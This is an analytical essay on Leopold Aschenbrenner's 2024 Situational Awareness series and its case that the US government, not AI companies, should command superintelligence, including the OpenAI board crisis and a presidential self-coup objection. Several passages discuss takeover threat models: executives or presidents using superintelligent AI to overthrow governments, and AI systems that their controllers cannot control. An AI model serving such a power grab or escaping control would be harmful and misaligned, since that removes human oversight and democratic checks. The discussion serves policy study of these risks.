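# The legitimacy argument for a government AGI project in 2024 lab-insider essays

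## Who wrote the essays, and what do they predict?

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, about 165 pages in all. He published it in June 2024, two months after he lost a research job at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Most of the series is about how fast artificial intelligence will advance. On politics, it concludes that the United States government will take charge of building the most powerful AI systems by about 2027 or 2028.

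That conclusion combines two independent claims, and Aschenbrenner holds both. The first is a forecast that the government will step in. The second is the legitimacy argument, which holds that only a constitutional government may rightly command power on such a scale. In *The Project*, the fourth part of Situational Awareness, he writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", but a few pages later he calls a government effort the only sane option available.

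AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the cognitive work of human professionals, including AI research. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than the most capable humans. An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that occurs when AI systems take over AI research. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their most sensitive possession is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that is the trained AI, because anyone who copies the file has the AI. The Project is Aschenbrenner's name for the government AGI effort he forecasts, whatever its legal form.

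### The author and his dismissal

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and graduated first in his class from Columbia University at 19. *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?* (Cassidy, 2026) recounts that he worked at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and then joined OpenAI. He spent about a year there on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than humans. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

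OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking sensitive information. He says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also says he had earlier given board members a memo on what he considered OpenAI's very weak protection against foreign spies, and that the company told him this memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his departure, and it disputes his description of its security.

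The essays repeat throughout the complaint behind Aschenbrenner's quarrel with the lab over security. He writes that private AI efforts "might as well be directly delivering superintelligence to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). He had seen the lab's security from the inside and also had a grievance about it, so an outsider in 2024 could not easily tell how much of the complaint came from what he had seen and how much from the grievance.

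*Situational Awareness* has five parts. The first covers the path from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to AGI, and the second the path from AGI to superintelligence. The third covers the problems along the way: the industrial build-out, security at the labs, control of systems smarter than people, and the contest with China. The fourth forecasts the government project. In the last, *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner sets out what he calls "AGI Realism", which holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up". He uses it to argue against both people who want to pause AI and enthusiasts who, in his view, deny the risks because they do not really believe in AGI.

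### The steps of the forecast

Aschenbrenner based his forecast on the growth in computing power used to train the largest AI systems. He estimated that it had multiplied by about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year for almost a decade, or tenfold every two years. In the interview with Patel, he projected this trend forward from the cluster of linked chips on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. The chip counts from 2024 on are in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

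| Year | Power | Chips | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 megawatts | 25,000 of the older A100 | $500 million |
| 2024 | 100 megawatts | 100,000 | Billions |
| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | 1 million | Tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | 10 million | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 gigawatts | 100 million | $1 trillion |

The last of these clusters would draw more than a fifth of current US electricity production.

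Besides hardware, Aschenbrenner counts growth from better algorithms, which get more out of each chip, and from "unhobbling", his term for removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. His main example is thinking time. GPT-4 could reason usefully for a few hundred tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. A person thinks at perhaps 100 tokens a minute, so this was equivalent to about three minutes of human thought. A model that could reason coherently for a few million tokens could do the equivalent of several months of work on a single problem. He guessed that developers would need six months to three years to learn how to train models that teach themselves to do this.

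Putting these trends together, Aschenbrenner expected models smarter than most college graduates by 2025 or 2026. By 2027 or 2028 he expected AGI in the form of a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that takes on a job much as a new colleague would. The date is less certain than the 2027 that people usually cite and that appears in the interview's title. He told Patel his best guess was that "true AGI" would come with a cluster in the 10-gigawatt range, which he projected for 2028, though he said it might come sooner.

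In Aschenbrenner's scenario, once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it speeds up its own development. He pictures "a hundred million AGIs furiously automating AI research" and fitting a decade of advances into one year. This intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030.

If a decade of technology can arrive in a year, a lead of a few months could be a decisive military advantage, so large that a rival could neither resist nor deter the country that held it. Aschenbrenner thinks the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He expects China to mount its own large AGI effort and to steal from the American labs. Stealing the model weights would give China the finished product.

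In Aschenbrenner's account, the US government acts before the intelligence explosion. The mood in Washington turns somber around 2026 or 2027, as AI systems give their first frightening demonstrations, and the government AGI project, which he calls The Project, is under way "by late 26/27/28". A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading labs "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his).

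He thinks the labs will probably either deal with the Defense Department roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the government and the big cloud-computing companies. Either would be soft nationalization, in which the state gains control through contracts, security rules, stakes or legal powers while the companies stay private. He considers full nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets, possible but less likely. Because his forecast covers everything from a defense contract to a state takeover, it could come true more easily than the talk of an "AGI Manhattan Project" suggests.

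Aschenbrenner calls this sequence the single most likely scenario among many, and writes that he has "almost certainly" got important parts wrong. If AGI arrived late, every step that depends on it would be delayed too.

On November 24, 2026, Aschenbrenner told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, two years earlier than the essays predicted, as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) gives the intermediate steps in *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入*. He expects Claude, Anthropic's model, to automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, and automated researchers better than any human to appear by the end of that year. He concedes in the letter that he assumed the curve behind the Claude figures and did not fit it to data.

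The new dates leave less time for the political part of the forecast. Under the 2024 dates, a government that started The Project in 2027 would have had about a year to secure the labs and organize a merged team before the intelligence explosion. The explosion would already be under way at that point under the 2026 dates. Aschenbrenner had warned in Situational Awareness that a government stepping in only at the very end would make things "far more chaotic".

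### The fund

On the day the series came out, Patel told his listeners that Aschenbrenner was launching an investment firm with anchor investments from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and from the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The firm is named after the series. Working from regulatory filings, the blogger kiankyars (2026) dates the main fund's first sale to investors to November 1, 2024. Residual Research's *The Fund That Read Its Own Essay* names a second founder, the researcher Carl Shulman, and adds that Aschenbrenner has reportedly put nearly all of his own wealth into the fund.

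Aschenbrenner's fund grew very quickly. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) put it at $1.5 billion in October 2025. The following March, Fortune (2026) described a portfolio that favored electricity and computing capacity over the companies that build AI models. Then in July 2026 AI stocks fell. The fund had borrowed heavily from Wall Street banks to enlarge its bets, as Cassidy recounts, and had to sell most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount to repay its lenders. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) says the fund "nearly blew up" days before Aschenbrenner's wedding.

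Reports differ on the fund's size before the crash. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the Financial Times, gives more than $20 billion, while Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, citing CNBC, gives a peak of $45 billion. The higher figure fits the other numbers better. Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund lost 67% in July, and Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, estimates the loss at $30 billion, which together imply about $45 billion at the start of the month. Both Hedgeweek reports give the fund's remaining assets as about $10 billion in November 2026, mostly in private companies. That includes a stake in Anthropic estimated at $5 billion. Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Prajan 2026, *On Leopold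 Aschenbrenner*).

These interests are a reason to give less weight to Aschenbrenner's word on timelines, though they do not make the argument wrong. He gains when other investors come to believe that AI will advance fast. This was true even before the fund existed, because by his own account he had made a large bet on Nvidia with borrowed money in early 2023. His timelines therefore need support from people who have no financial stake in them.

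His financial interest in The Project itself is less clear, and it has changed. In early 2026 the fund held suppliers of power and computing capacity, so it would have profited if Congress had spent trillions on both. By November its largest private holding was Anthropic, a frontier lab of the kind The Project would absorb. A forced merger could wipe out much of a shareholder's gain, or it could bring Anthropic the biggest defense contract in history, depending on terms that the essays don't specify.

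His record as an investor is limited evidence for or against the essays. Stephen Witt of The New Yorker, whom Prajan quotes, credits them with foreseeing that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defense budget by 2027, that Chinese spies would target AI companies, that traditional software firms would struggle, and that AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. These predictions were impressive for June 2024 and are good reason to take the technical half of the forecast seriously. The July crash does little to weaken that case, since a fund with that much borrowed money can fail because of bad timing alone. But the predictions Witt lists all concern technology, business or espionage, so their accuracy is not evidence about who should command a superintelligence.

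### One insider

In 2024 the case for a government project was in effect the view of one former employee, though it is often treated as the view from inside the labs, because no comparable argument from anyone else who had left a frontier lab became widely known that year. Other staff wanted the labs to behave better and to answer to outsiders. In the same week that the series came out, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called on the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff take safety concerns to boards, regulators and the public without retaliation. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and urged OpenAI to put safety first. Neither Leike nor the letter called for the state to take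 over the work.

Aschenbrenner offers some secondhand evidence that others shared his view. He writes that he often raised The Project with friends in San Francisco, that most had never considered it, and that once they did, most found it obvious. His year at OpenAI makes him a credible source on some points, such as how loosely a lab guards its secrets and how few internal controls bind its staff. It gives him no special knowledge of Congress, the courts or the military, and the legitimacy argument depends at least as much on them. He says he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in technology, and that he thought the same about AGI until he worked at a lab.

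## Why does the argument say no startup should command superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner never lays out the legitimacy argument step by step. He makes most of it in a few paragraphs of *The Project*, under the heading "A sane chain of command for superintelligence", and adds to it in footnotes and in his interview with Patel. Put in order, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence will be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in the world.
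2. Whoever commands it could overthrow the government.
3. Democratic societies have settled that elected governments control military force.
4. Constitutional institutions have restrained the people who control that force for more than two centuries, while the AI labs' own governance failed its first test.
5. Therefore a constitutional government, and no company, should command superintelligence.

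Situational Awareness presents the view that no startup should command superintelligence as the cautious one. It describes the alternative as a radical bet that private chief executives with military power will become benevolent dictators.

Aschenbrenner wants a "sane" chain of command. The chapter never uses the word "legitimacy", and he offers no theory of what entitles anyone to rule, whether elections, consent or law. A chain of command is the ordered set of people entitled to give and approve orders for a weapon or force. It could be sane because the right people are in it, because they keep each other in check, or because they decide well. Aschenbrenner moves between these meanings without saying so, which makes his argument harder to assess than it looks.

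The list also lacks a step, because "no company should command it" implies "a government should" only if somebody has to be in command and the only candidates are companies and governments. Aschenbrenner fills this gap by forecasting that training clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and leave only two or three leading developers, so power will be concentrated whatever anyone prefers. He thinks publishing the models for everyone to use would not help, because China could run them on more hardware than America has and terrorist groups would get new weapons of mass destruction. He compares that option to having no government at all, which he thinks leads to tyranny more often than to freedom.

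### Could a chief executive overthrow the government?

The first premise depends on the forecast that an intelligence explosion would produce a decade or more of advances in military technology in about a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and disagrees with Aschenbrenner on much else, mostly accepts it. In *The Leopold Model* he puts the chance that a lead of a few months would decide a military conflict at 90%, if superintelligence is possible. He is much less sure about the technology, giving only about even odds that the trends in computing power will turn into abilities roughly as Aschenbrenner expects.

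The words "at least at first" limit the claim. Aschenbrenner expects companies to sell civilian uses of superintelligence once the most dangerous period has passed, just as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. His argument is about who should command during an emergency, though he doesn't say how long the emergency would last or who would declare it over.

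The second premise is about coups. Aschenbrenner writes that if private labs develop superintelligence, individual chief executives may well have the power "to literally coup the US government". A coup usually needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and fails if enough of them refuse. A chief executive today similarly depends on the engineers who run the company's systems, and they can walk out or talk to the press. Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that once labs have superintelligence, a coup would not need their employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them.

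Aschenbrenner told Patel that lab employees have a great deal of power now, as the fight over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023 had shown, but that they will lose it as their work is automated, leaving a few people at the top "with their armies of automated AIs". The footnote's argument therefore depends on the AIs obeying the chief executive. Aschenbrenner considers reliable control of superintelligence an unsolved problem. If it stays unsolved, the country will face a different emergency, in which the chief executive can't control the AIs either.

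Patel argued that the danger was not new, because Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, could already order his engineers to find unknown flaws in Windows and break into the president's computer. Aschenbrenner answered that the government would shut Microsoft down. That is a good answer today, because the government is much stronger than any company. The second premise therefore depends on a company's AI becoming stronger than anything the government could send against it, including police officers sent to cut the power to its data centers.

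The premise that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's forecast that, if a lab developed superintelligence tomorrow, "of course the Feds would step in". If the government could step in, the chief executive could not overthrow it. The two claims are consistent only if the government acts before the system is strong enough to resist, so the danger Aschenbrenner describes is that the government acts too late. Mowshowitz takes that danger seriously in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). He says anyone running a lab in this situation would be foolish not to consider whether to be taken over by the government or to take over the government instead.

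Mowshowitz also offers a stronger version of the premise, in which superintelligent systems are the weapons that matter, so "either the government has them, or they're not the government". A lab that held them would become the government in practice, even if its chief executive had no political ambitions. This makes it hard to defend leaving superintelligence to private firms on the ground that they should stay free of the state, since a firm with that much power would no longer be private in any useful sense. But it doesn't establish who ought to hold the power, because a usurper with the strongest weapons would also be a government.

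### Nuclear weapons and the public peace

Aschenbrenner uses nuclear weapons as an analogy for who should control superintelligence. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk, or the board of some nonprofit, with final command of the US nuclear arsenal. Most people would find that intolerable, however much they admired Musk. He adds that the country doesn't keep the government's nuclear power in check by letting many companies own arsenals. Speaking with Patel, he went further and mocked the idea of extending the Second Amendment right to bear arms until each state had its own nuclear weapons.

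Aschenbrenner wants to divide superintelligence between government and business the way American law divides nuclear technology. In 1946 Congress made nuclear material a government monopoly under a civilian commission. In 1954 it allowed private companies to own reactors, so businesses could run power stations while the state kept control of weapons.

The comparison with nuclear weapons clarifies his objection to putting superintelligence under the "unilateral command of a random CEO". The president alone can order a US nuclear strike, but voters choose the president for a fixed term, and Congress can remove a president who abuses the office. The legitimacy argument rests on this difference in how presidents and chief executives gain and lose power, so it would hold even if the chief executive were wiser. Whether those limits would still bind a president who commanded a superintelligence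 is a separate question.

The comparison is weaker on how the weapon is made. Aschenbrenner notes that private companies help make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Boeing likewise builds a bomber and hands it over. A lab that trains a superintelligence possesses it from the moment training ends, because the model weights are on its computers. To keep the maker and the commander apart, as the nuclear rules do, the government would have to control the data center before training finished. A contract like Boeing's, which Aschenbrenner thinks is one of the most likely forms for The Project, would not by itself give the government that control. He concedes that his version of the project would be "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of weapons of mass destruction.

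A second weakness is that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would be used for almost everything. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to the essays, compares AI with electricity instead. Private inventors developed electricity and private companies still produce most of it, even though no modern army can fight without it. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing. The government depends on all of them for its military strength, but it is just a customer. Democracies therefore have settled practices for both weapons and technologies with many uses, and superintelligence would fall under both.

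Patel made a similar point about fertilizer. A modern fertilizer manufacturer could have blown up ancient Rome and could probably blow up Washington, and other private firms control vital resources such as the water supply, yet society has lived with this quite well. Aschenbrenner replied that the pace would be different, with a century of new weapons arriving in a few years, and that "the industrial fertilizer guy cannot overthrow the US government". The reply is fair, and it shows how much the argument depends on its second premise. Electricity companies can stay private because none of them could use electricity to seize the state. If a lab with superintelligence could not seize the state either, the third premise would give the government no special claim to command it.

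Aschenbrenner illustrates the third premise with the *Landfrieden*, or public peace, of the Holy Roman Empire. In medieval Germany, nobles and towns could lawfully settle a grievance by feud, a small private war. In 1495 an imperial assembly at Worms banned feuds permanently, and a new imperial court was set up to hear disputes instead. He told Patel that when someone from the next town committed a crime, "you didn't start a battle between the towns" but went to court. He calls this a 500-year civilizational achievement and argues that private companies with superintelligence would undo it. In a footnote to the essay, he makes the same point without the German history and praises governments for "having the biggest guns".

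The *Landfrieden* supports only half of Aschenbrenner's argument. It is good evidence that people are better off when courts replace private war, but the emperor did not have superior force. The princes kept their own armies, and the court relied on them to carry out its judgments, so it often could not enforce a ruling against a strong prince. In 1618 the Empire fell into the Thirty Years' War, which Aschenbrenner told Patel killed up to half the population across a large part of Germany. He could answer that this proves his point, because a court without superior force behind it cannot keep the peace. If so, the later states that did disarm their nobles are a better example than the *Landfrieden*.

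### The appeal to Burke

The fourth premise is about track records. Aschenbrenner calls his reasoning "simply a Burkean argument", after Edmund Burke, the British politician who attacked the French Revolution in 1790. Burke held that old institutions contain the experience of many generations, most of which nobody could write down, and that people should be slow to replace them with something designed from theory. Aschenbrenner applies this to the American constitution and courts, and to habits such as generals refusing illegal orders. He points out that the US military could already kill almost every civilian in the country or seize power, and has done neither. He contrasts this record with the "special AI lab governance structures", which were new and designed from theory.

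Patel argued that the balance between private companies and the government has also lasted for hundreds of years, so a follower of Burke might want to leave the companies alone. Aschenbrenner said this balance held because the government always had the biggest guns. Both are right about the past. Americans inherited private industry and public control of force together, and never had to choose between them because no product of private industry was strong enough to threaten the state.

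Burke's caution also counts against The Project, because the merged lab would be as new as anything OpenAI's founders designed. Its nearest precedent is the Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner admits that Congress and even the vice president did not know about that. He wants the Senate to confirm the key officials this time, but he concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate. Supervision by old institutions is better than nothing, but it is not equivalent to 200 years of experience with the lab itself.

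The record of the old institutions is also less clean than Aschenbrenner suggests. When Patel objected that they had nearly broken several times, Aschenbrenner replied, "They didn't break the first time they were tested." But the first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, lasted eight years before the present one replaced it, and the present one did not prevent a civil war. American government earned its reputation by failing, being repaired and carrying on. The labs have had only a few years to do the same, so their governance is mostly untested, which is a weaker criticism than saying it is bad. That criticism may still be enough for Aschenbrenner's argument. If superintelligence arrives by 2030, the labs will not have time to build a record, and someone who has to choose now may reasonably prefer the institution that has one.

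That preference assumes that the government's record will still be a useful guide once superintelligence exists. Mowshowitz thinks that superintelligence "quite obviously invalidates that test", because the arrangements of power that made the old checks work would no longer exist. If he is right, the government's long record is much weaker evidence than it appears, and the fourth premise gives little reason to prefer either side.

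### Right, restraint and competence

Aschenbrenner uses these premises to support three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Premises it needs | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Right: a constitutional government is entitled to command superintelligence, and a company is not | 1, 2 and 3 | Superintelligence turning out to be more like electricity than like a weapon |
| Restraint: public institutions prevent abuse better than company ones do | 2 and 4 | Lab governance that works, or public checks that fail once the state has superintelligence |
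| Competence: a government project would handle the dangers better | None of the four | A government that is slower, less expert or no more secure than the labs |

This part of the argument concerns who has the right to command superintelligence, not who would do it best. No country lets a private citizen command its army just because that citizen is the best general available. Even if OpenAI had faultless internal controls and the most careful staff in the world, it would still have no mandate from anyone outside the company.

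The argument has a limit that Aschenbrenner does not discuss. "As a society, we've decided democratic governments should control the military", he writes in Situational Awareness, and the society he has in mind is American. Elections give the US government authority over its forces on behalf of its citizens, but no mandate from the rest of the world to hold a weapon that no other country could resist. He does propose a coalition of allies, partly as an extra check on the use of superintelligence, and an offer to share the benefits more widely. These might make American command easier for other countries to accept, but the third premise does not justify it to them.

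Aschenbrenner also does not treat the claim that a chief executive has no right to command superintelligence as sufficient by itself. Patel asked him whether he would still want a national project if China were not close behind. Aschenbrenner said that Russia and others would still have to be kept out, but agreed that if AGI had arrived in 2005, when America had no serious rival, there would have been "more scope for less government involvement". Yet a chief executive in 2005 would have had no more right to command a superintelligence than one in 2028. His answer suggests that foreign rivals and the security of the labs matter more to his argument than his language about chief executives and nuclear buttons implies. In the essay, he says that security alone is, "in some sense", sufficient to require the government project.

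He writes that the labs have not shown the "competence, trustworthiness, or seriousness" that their own goal demands, but he is also "not confident" that a government project would be competent. He argues only that the government would be the better choice, and most of his argument concerns espionage and the pressure of commercial races, which have nothing to do with who was elected.

Restraint and competence may even conflict. Aschenbrenner describes the intelligence explosion as something like a war, in which leaders would have to decide within days, on unclear evidence, whether to halt a training run while China might be catching up. He told Patel that this calls for a chain of command more than for "a deliberative regulatory scheme". But courts, congressional hearings and elections restrain governments largely by making them deliberate. Mowshowitz says the point of a liberal government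 is that "when it makes terrible decisions it still turns out fine", because there is time to notice a mistake and correct it. That is a reason to trust such a government over decades, but not to expect good technical decisions in a crisis that lasts a year and may allow no second attempt. The appeal to Burke relies on the record of deliberative government, so the more The Project gives up deliberation for speed, the less that record supports it.

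At one point Aschenbrenner stops defending the claim about what is right and instead predicts what officials will think. A "true libertarian", he writes, may disagree and be happy for Musk and Altman to command arsenals of their own, but officials in Washington will not see it that way once national security is at stake. This prediction gives a reader who rejects the third premise no reason to accept it. *The Leopold Model* notes that the essays often mix description with prescription, and here the mixing makes a disputed principle look like a prediction.

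### What the OpenAI board crisis shows

The main evidence that lab governance fails is one event at OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, when it needed more money than donors would give, it set up a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. As the legal and security site Lawfare explains, the nonprofit's board controlled this company, which had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission of building safe AGI that benefits everyone. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares. In theory, the board could overrule the chief executive and the investors whenever the mission required it.

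On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. The board had six members: Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner (Fan and Nguyen, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*). In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

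Altman's dismissal lasted four days. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Nadella openly backed Altman, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Good Morning America reported that Microsoft then announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit. Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors, including Toner, lost their seats. Before his dismissal, Altman had tried to remove Toner from the board after she co-wrote a paper that criticized OpenAI's safety practices, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*.

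The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which were that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the board had acted within its powers, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had acted quickly, without warning the main interested parties, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilize the company. According to the summary, concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its research did not influence the decision. The evidence behind these findings is not public because OpenAI released only the summary and not the report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. The board that released the summary had just expressed full confidence in Altman.

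Aschenbrenner says the special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", and he told Patel that he distrusts "corporate governance in general". He worked at OpenAI during the crisis and was one of the few employees who did not sign the staff letter. But by the Monday after the dismissal, he thought the old directors should probably resign because they had lost the employees' trust. He objected to the letter because it did not call for an independent board. He saw the staff's revolt as a kind of direct democracy, and thought it showed why a lab needs representative bodies that can deliberate.

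Mowshowitz points out that the same events could be read the opposite way. In that reading, the board was the rightful parliament, and Altman was a popular demagogue who overthrew it by threatening to tear everything down unless he got his way and making "promises of spoils to his elite". The events could also be read as democracy in action, except that the voters were fooled and chose wrong. Mowshowitz himself prefers to compare the staff to skilled workers who refused to serve new rulers they did not trust. He infers that gifted researchers in China might also decline to give their best to a government they dislike.

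The choice of reading matters because the fault lies in a different place under each one. If the board was incompetent, better directors might have succeeded with the same structure. If a demagogue overthrew a lawful parliament, the design was sound on paper but failed because the people and the money followed him. Governments have fallen the same way, so that failure would be a warning about checks and balances everywhere. If the staff were right to revolt, the final check on the lab's leadership worked, though nobody had planned it.

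The published facts favor a mixture of these readings. WilmerHale's account that the directors handled the dismissal badly supports the first. But the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and still could not keep him out. Handling it better probably would not have changed that, because Microsoft was ready to hire the whole leadership and nearly all the staff were ready to follow. A board that can legally fire the chief executive but controls neither the workforce nor the funding has much less power than its charter suggests. This counts against OpenAI's design whether the directors' reasons were good or bad.

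It is less clear that the finding applies to the situation Aschenbrenner fears. The employees' threat to leave was the main reason Altman came back. According to Aschenbrenner's own footnote, a lab on the edge of superintelligence would have replaced most of those employees with AI. A board could then dismiss a chief executive without losing the company if the AI systems took orders from the board. If they took orders from the chief executive, the board would be even more helpless than it was in 2023. The outcome would depend on who held the credentials to the systems, which we can't infer from the events of 2023.

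OpenAI's crisis disproves the idea that a nonprofit board with full legal control is enough to keep an AI company to its mission. But one case cannot show that every form of corporate governance would fail, because the labs differ. In 2023 Google DeepMind was a division of a listed company whose two founders held most of the votes, and Anthropic had just created a trust with the power to elect a growing share of its directors. Neither arrangement had faced anything like OpenAI's crisis. By WilmerHale's account, the crisis also did not test the most important power in OpenAI's design, the power to hold back a dangerous system against investors' wishes. The fourth premise's comparison is therefore lopsided, because it sets two centuries of American government against four days at one company.

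The defeated directors, Toner and McCauley (2024), wrote in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". That is close to Aschenbrenner's view of the labs, and it comes from people who had tried to make self-governance work. They stood by their decision to dismiss Altman, and they also had reason to blame the structure for a defeat that others blamed on them. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI ethics, had reached a similar conclusion within weeks of the crisis, observing in *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that OpenAI had come out of it with a board like that of any other technology startup. But all three wanted outsiders to oversee the companies, and Toner and McCauley asked specifically for government regulation. If a lab cannot govern itself, someone else needs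 to hold it to account, but it takes a further argument to show that the government should command it.

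## Would government control prevent the abuse of power it is meant to prevent?

The Project would take control of superintelligence away from chief executives and give it to the president or an official the president appoints. A system that would let a chief executive overthrow the government would let the president or that official do the same, and they would already be inside the government. In what political scientists call a self-coup, a leader who already holds office takes over the powers of the legislature or the courts, or refuses to leave when the term ends.

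Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection with Aschenbrenner in June 2024, during an argument about who should lead AI development. It is the most damaging objection to the legitimacy argument because it accepts the argument's assumptions about the technology. Anyone who believes that superintelligence could topple a government has to ask what every possible owner might do with it, including the government.

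### Patel's matrix

Patel argued that the state already has a monopoly on the lawful use of force, and that the Project would add a superintelligence that nobody outside the Project could use. He preferred to let companies sell AGI to everyone, so that McDonald's, JP Morgan and small startups would all have AGI workers and the gains would spread as they did in the Industrial Revolution. Aschenbrenner replied that this could end with one chief executive holding the most powerful weapon ever made. Patel answered that if AI gives the head of a company the means to stage a coup, "the same capabilities are going to be true of the government project".

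Patel thought Donald Trump was the most likely person to be president in 2025, and he contrasted that prospect with Aschenbrenner's distrust of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Aschenbrenner had addressed the point in his essay only in a parenthesis, writing that America will need the government "regardless of the Administration".

Patel then considered fast and slow progress separately. If one lab reached superintelligence a year ahead of the others, he would worry about its chief executive and be very concerned about Trump in the same position. If progress were slower, he would prefer private companies. He concluded that a government-led project was obviously better "in no part of this matrix".

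Patel has a preference only if AI progress is slow. If it is fast, as Aschenbrenner predicts, Patel finds both options alarming and does not rank them. He later allows that Aschenbrenner might have a point if AI went from AGI to superintelligence within a year. Aschenbrenner therefore has to show only that a president would be easier to restrain than a chief executive when progress is very fast, not that governments are better at running AI in general.

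Patel also argued for delay. He called nationalization "a one-way function" because a government that has taken over the labs can't go back, and he thought the government should wait until it knows how fast AI is advancing. Aschenbrenner largely agreed. He did not want to nationalize the labs immediately, and he expected Washington to act too late, as it had with Covid. The two men disagreed more about whether anything would restrain a president who had the system than about timing.

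### Congress, the courts and the allies

Aschenbrenner answered with a list of checks: Congress, the courts, the First Amendment, foreign allies, and AI systems that follow the constitution. Most of these work by withholding something the president needs, so they stop working once the president no longer needs it.

Congress would have to appropriate trillions of dollars for The Project, so it would have bargaining power while the data centers were being built. It could, for example, refuse to pay until the president accepted outside inspectors. It would lose most of that power once the data centers were running. Senate confirmation of the project's leaders, which Aschenbrenner also wants, is similarly limited, because senators vote only once, before an official takes office, and the president can later dismiss that official and put an acting replacement in charge for months.

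Courts can rule against a president, but they rely on the executive branch to carry out the ruling. The First Amendment helps only if someone outside the project knows what is happening. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness calls for the core researchers to work in a secure facility under constant monitoring, with extreme vetting and less freedom to leave. These rules would help keep out Chinese spies, but they would also make it harder for a researcher to warn a senator or a newspaper about the president.

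Controls on staff have the same double effect, protecting a superintelligence from junior people but leaving it more reliably under the control of senior ones. Aschenbrenner fears that rogue lab employees could misuse such a system, and Patel asked whether a government project would have rogue employees too. Aschenbrenner replied that the government had decades of experience with nuclear weapons and took the problem seriously. That is a good reason to expect less theft and sabotage than at a startup.

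Aschenbrenner's model for working with allies is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. He would bring in Britain, the home of DeepMind, along with other NATO members and the Asian countries that supply chips. The precedent is not encouraging. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the secret agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research. In January 1948, when America could already build bombs without British help, Britain gave up the veto over their use that it had won less than five years earlier.

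Countries that make chips would have more leverage than Britain had, as long as The Project needed their chips. But they would mainly care about how America used superintelligence abroad. A treaty partner seems unlikely to stop a president from using it against Congress.

*An international project to develop AGI*, from Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, also considers sharing control between countries. It tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible way to govern the arrival of superintelligence. But one of the main reservations it gives is that such a project could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

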